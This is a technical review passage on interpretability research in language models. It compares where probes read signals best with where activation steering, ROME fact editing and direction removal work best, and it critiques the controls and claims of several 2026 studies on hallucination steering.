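A change made at an early layer passes through more later layers than one made at a late layer. Each of those layers can strengthen or weaken it, so acting early can make the change at the output larger or smaller than acting late would. If every layer strengthens the change by 5%, a change made 20 layers before the output ends up 2.65 times as large, and one made 4 layers before it ends up 1.22 times as large. If every layer weakens it by 5%, the figures are 0.36 and 0.81.

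*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B resisted steering more clearly at layer 33 than at layer 50, where the steering features came from. It proposes that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process and correct the change. The researchers chose layer 33 because it gave more interpretable results, so this explanation is a hypothesis that the comparison was not designed to test.

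A signal can also be easiest to read at a layer so late that almost no computation remains after it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* found that probes for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B worked best at layer 27, the model's last layer (counting from 0). The paper used a separate classifier to estimate the probability of joy in the model's text. Adding a "joy" direction at layer 27 raised that probability by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction did. Adding joy directions at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55.

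The paper describes this as a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares editing four layers with editing one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, with an interval that just includes zero. Across three models, the best layers for steering were at depths of 0.48 to 0.74, and the best layers for reading were at 0.29 to 1.00. In one of the three, reading peaked before steering. The paper calls the steering band an architectural invariant, which is a strong claim to base on three models.

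Later layers can also compensate for a change. In one experiment, steering along a probe's weights at a single layer did not alter the model's behaviour, and probes at later layers showed the effect disappearing after a few layers. Steering at a range of layers made the effect last to the output. *Stories in Space* (2026), which reports the experiment, attributes the fading to self-repair, but it could happen without any repair. The added vector may still be in the residual stream while the later probes read other directions, and as the hidden states grow, the vector would make up a smaller share of them. Measuring the stream along the original direction at each later layer would help separate these explanations.

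In either case, a sweep that edits one layer at a time can underestimate the effect of every layer it tests. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* therefore steers a block of five neighbouring layers, which it chooses by a causal sweep rather than by probe scores.

Darade and Thorat showed with small transformers that a model may not use a readable signal at all. Barez and colleagues list this among the main problems with probes. Suppose the first two numbers in a hidden state both track an error, but later layers use only the second. A probe that relies on the first number can be perfectly accurate, but steering that number changes only the probe's score.

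*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found this pattern after using sparse autoencoders to split hidden states into features. Changing the features that only the probe relied on affected the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while changing a set of features that mattered to both affected both.

Probes that score almost perfectly at every layer may not help in choosing where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probe scores of at least 0.999 at every layer of two models that process images and text. In Chameleon-7B, editing a single direction at layer 5 had a strong selective effect (33.2 percentage points), but the effect of editing varied by layer. In BAGEL, the corresponding edit had no effect distinguishable from chance, and editing 16 directions did no better than a control.

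### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers ran into the same problem earlier, when they tried to edit facts that models had learned. The editing method ROME rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. Its developers chose the layer through causal tracing, a form of patching. They add noise to the embeddings of the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore hidden states from the clean run and check whether the answer returns. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some states raised it to 0.462, half of the lost probability would return, a recovery of 0.5.

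*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best layers to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

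ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But they found the same lack of connection between tracing and editing success with other editing methods and models. They also designed a version of the editing task to match tracing as closely as possible. Tracing predicted success there, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

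The result makes sense because an edit can work at a different layer from the one where the model stores the fact. An edited MLP at layer 6 can add a new answer to the residual stream, and that answer may outweigh the old one that the model retrieves at layer 16.

Later results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that confirmed the result in additional models, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing pointed to layer 12, 16 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with an editing sweep in two models that generate text by filling in masked words, and found that the two methods' layer curves had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

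Some evidence also favours tracing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 3, editing layers chosen by tracing worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. Most differences were under half a point, and the last three layers are a weak baseline. Whether tracing helps seems to depend on the model, so a researcher who wants the best layer to edit still has to try editing several layers.

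### Removing a concept's direction

Henry, who measured how far concept directions turn in 29 models, also removed those directions while the models ran and measured each concept's separation score at the last layer. Removing the concept's own direction cut this separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. In all 472 combinations of model and concept compared, removing the concept's direction had a larger effect than removing any of ten random ones. This comparison leaves out 21 other combinations, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which removing the concept's direction did not reduce the separation.

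Random directions are a weak control. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/2,560, or 0.04%, of the squared length of any other. Henry notes this and warns against using the ratio between the two effects to measure strength. The removed direction is also close to the class-mean difference, which the separation score measures, so removing it is almost certain to lower the score immediately. It is more informative that later layers, where there are any, generally did not rebuild the whole difference. Removing the directions of other concepts, or directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, would be a harder test.

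To find where removal works best, Henry then compared the layer where the concept's separation peaks with the first layer after the segment in which the direction turns, when it has supposedly settled. Removing the later direction reduced the final separation more in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%). A later edit also leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the difference, so this result is not clear evidence that a settled direction makes a better probe.

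To separate these explanations, Henry chose control layers at similar depths without using the settling rule. An earlier version of this control was badly unbalanced because it removed the settled directions at an average of 2.57 layers but the control direction at only one. The settled directions won 94.5% of those comparisons. When each settled layer was matched with one control layer, they won 263 of 493 (53.3%), indistinguishable from chance. The earlier advantage was therefore mostly due to depth, and Henry withdrew the claim that the settled layer is a better place to intervene than others at a similar depth.

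The control is imperfect because 453 of the 493 cases needed at least one control layer from inside a segment. Every concept has a segment that runs to the end of the network, which leaves no later layer to compare. In a separate test on 13 models, the settled layers did better than randomly placed ones in 76.5% of cases, but in three of the models they did better in no more than half. The random layers weren't matched for depth, so this result can't restore the claim.

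In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, removing a concept's directions at all of its sites reduced the final separation less than removing one direction at the best site. This may be because an early removal changes the later hidden states, so the directions measured beforehand no longer fit them. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, removing all of them reduced the separation more for 13 of 16 concepts. In the smallest GPT-2, removal increased the final separation for 12 of 17 concepts.

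Separation inside a model also doesn't measure the model's behaviour, or even how well a probe can read the signal. Removing the estimated direction left a probe's AUROC unchanged at about 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2. Henry designed a test of how this removal affects the models' output but did not run it, so the 66.3% doesn't show that any model would have written something different.

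### Steering the rate of hallucination

*A Single Direction of Truth* tests whether the direction of a hallucination probe affects the model's output. O'Neill and colleagues took the probe's direction at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and added it to that layer once, as the model began to summarise a news article. They generated 128 summaries at each strength and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each contained a hallucination. At the strongest positive setting, 86% did. At the strongest negative setting, 35% did, but 84% of the summaries were repetitive, compared with under 5% at the positive end.

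The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but it is less clear what the direction controls. A repetitive summary makes few new claims, so it has fewer chances to include a false one. The same team had found that its probe scores repetitive text lowest, so the direction may mainly control whether the model repeats itself or makes things up. They steered only at layer 10, so the experiment can't show whether that is the best layer.

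Hundia and colleagues steered three models towards five behaviours in multiple-choice questions, trying 22 layers and five strengths for each. At each layer, they also measured how far apart the two classes were along the steering direction, relative to the spread. Steering at the layer with the greatest separation achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, so the layer where the classes were easiest to tell apart was usually a good place to steer. In all three models, this choice of layer fell furthest short of the best one for hallucination. The table shows the share of answers that matched the hallucination behaviour.

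| Model | No steering | Steering at the most separated layer | Steering at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

In Llama, the most separated layer achieved 27% of the available gain. Each figure comes from 50 test questions and has a standard error of up to 0.07, but that error would not easily explain the gaps in Gemma and Llama. The experiment also pushed models towards hallucination, and a layer that is good for causing errors may not be good for preventing them.

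In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent hallucinations in three models that read images. Each model saw an image with a short description and was asked whether the two matched, answering "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The researchers used the judgements of 40 volunteers to sort false descriptions into obvious ones, which most people caught within 15 seconds, and elusive ones, which most people missed or took a long time to find. For each type, they calculated the difference between the model's mean hidden states for false and accurate descriptions, then removed that difference from the hidden states.

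In the two models that Pang and colleagues compared layer by layer, directions taken from middle-to-late layers reduced errors most when removed. However, they removed the chosen direction at every layer, whichever layer it came from. Their sweep therefore shows which layers supply the most useful direction, but not where in the network the removal has its effect.

Errors also fell in different ways in different models. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, removing the obvious direction lowered the probability of a wrong answer to obvious cases by 35 percentage points, and nearly all of that probability moved to the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same change lowered it by 32 points, but 26 went to "Uncertain" and only 6 to the correct answer. Answering "Uncertain" may be better than answering wrongly, but it is not the same as interpreting the image correctly.

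The directions for obvious and elusive errors had a fairly low cosine similarity in early layers and became steadily more alike with depth. Pang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of error share some representations in the deeper layers. Alternatively, both directions may increasingly reflect the answer the model is about to give, since "No" is correct for both kinds of false description. Both directions are also computed by subtracting the same average for accurate descriptions, so errors in that average would make them look somewhat more alike at any layer.

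*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that steering neurons did not control whether models answered medical questions correctly. The study detected wrong answers in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Steering the neurons that had best separated right from wrong answers changed the output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit, and stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely.

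This is good evidence against one way of steering, but weaker evidence against steering in general. Vankadaru and colleagues intervened mainly at the layer where detection worked best, which the multiple-choice sweep suggests can be a poor place to intervene on hallucination. Some tests were also unlikely to detect an effect because they included so few wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave only 89 on one dataset, which leaves about 18 in the fifth of the data set aside for testing. Random neurons are not a neutral control either, because steering them may affect the same signal. In that model, 500 random neurons detected hallucination almost as well as the selected ones did (0.859 against 0.863).

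The kind of error could explain much of the disagreement. When a model summarises an article or checks a description against an image, the input contains the information it needs, and steering can change how closely it keeps to that information. A medical exam question requires the model to recall what it learned in training. If it never learned that two drugs interact, no direction at any layer can supply that fact, and steering could at most make the model decline to answer. Sweeping the steering layer in one model, on questions with and without a supporting document, would test this explanation.
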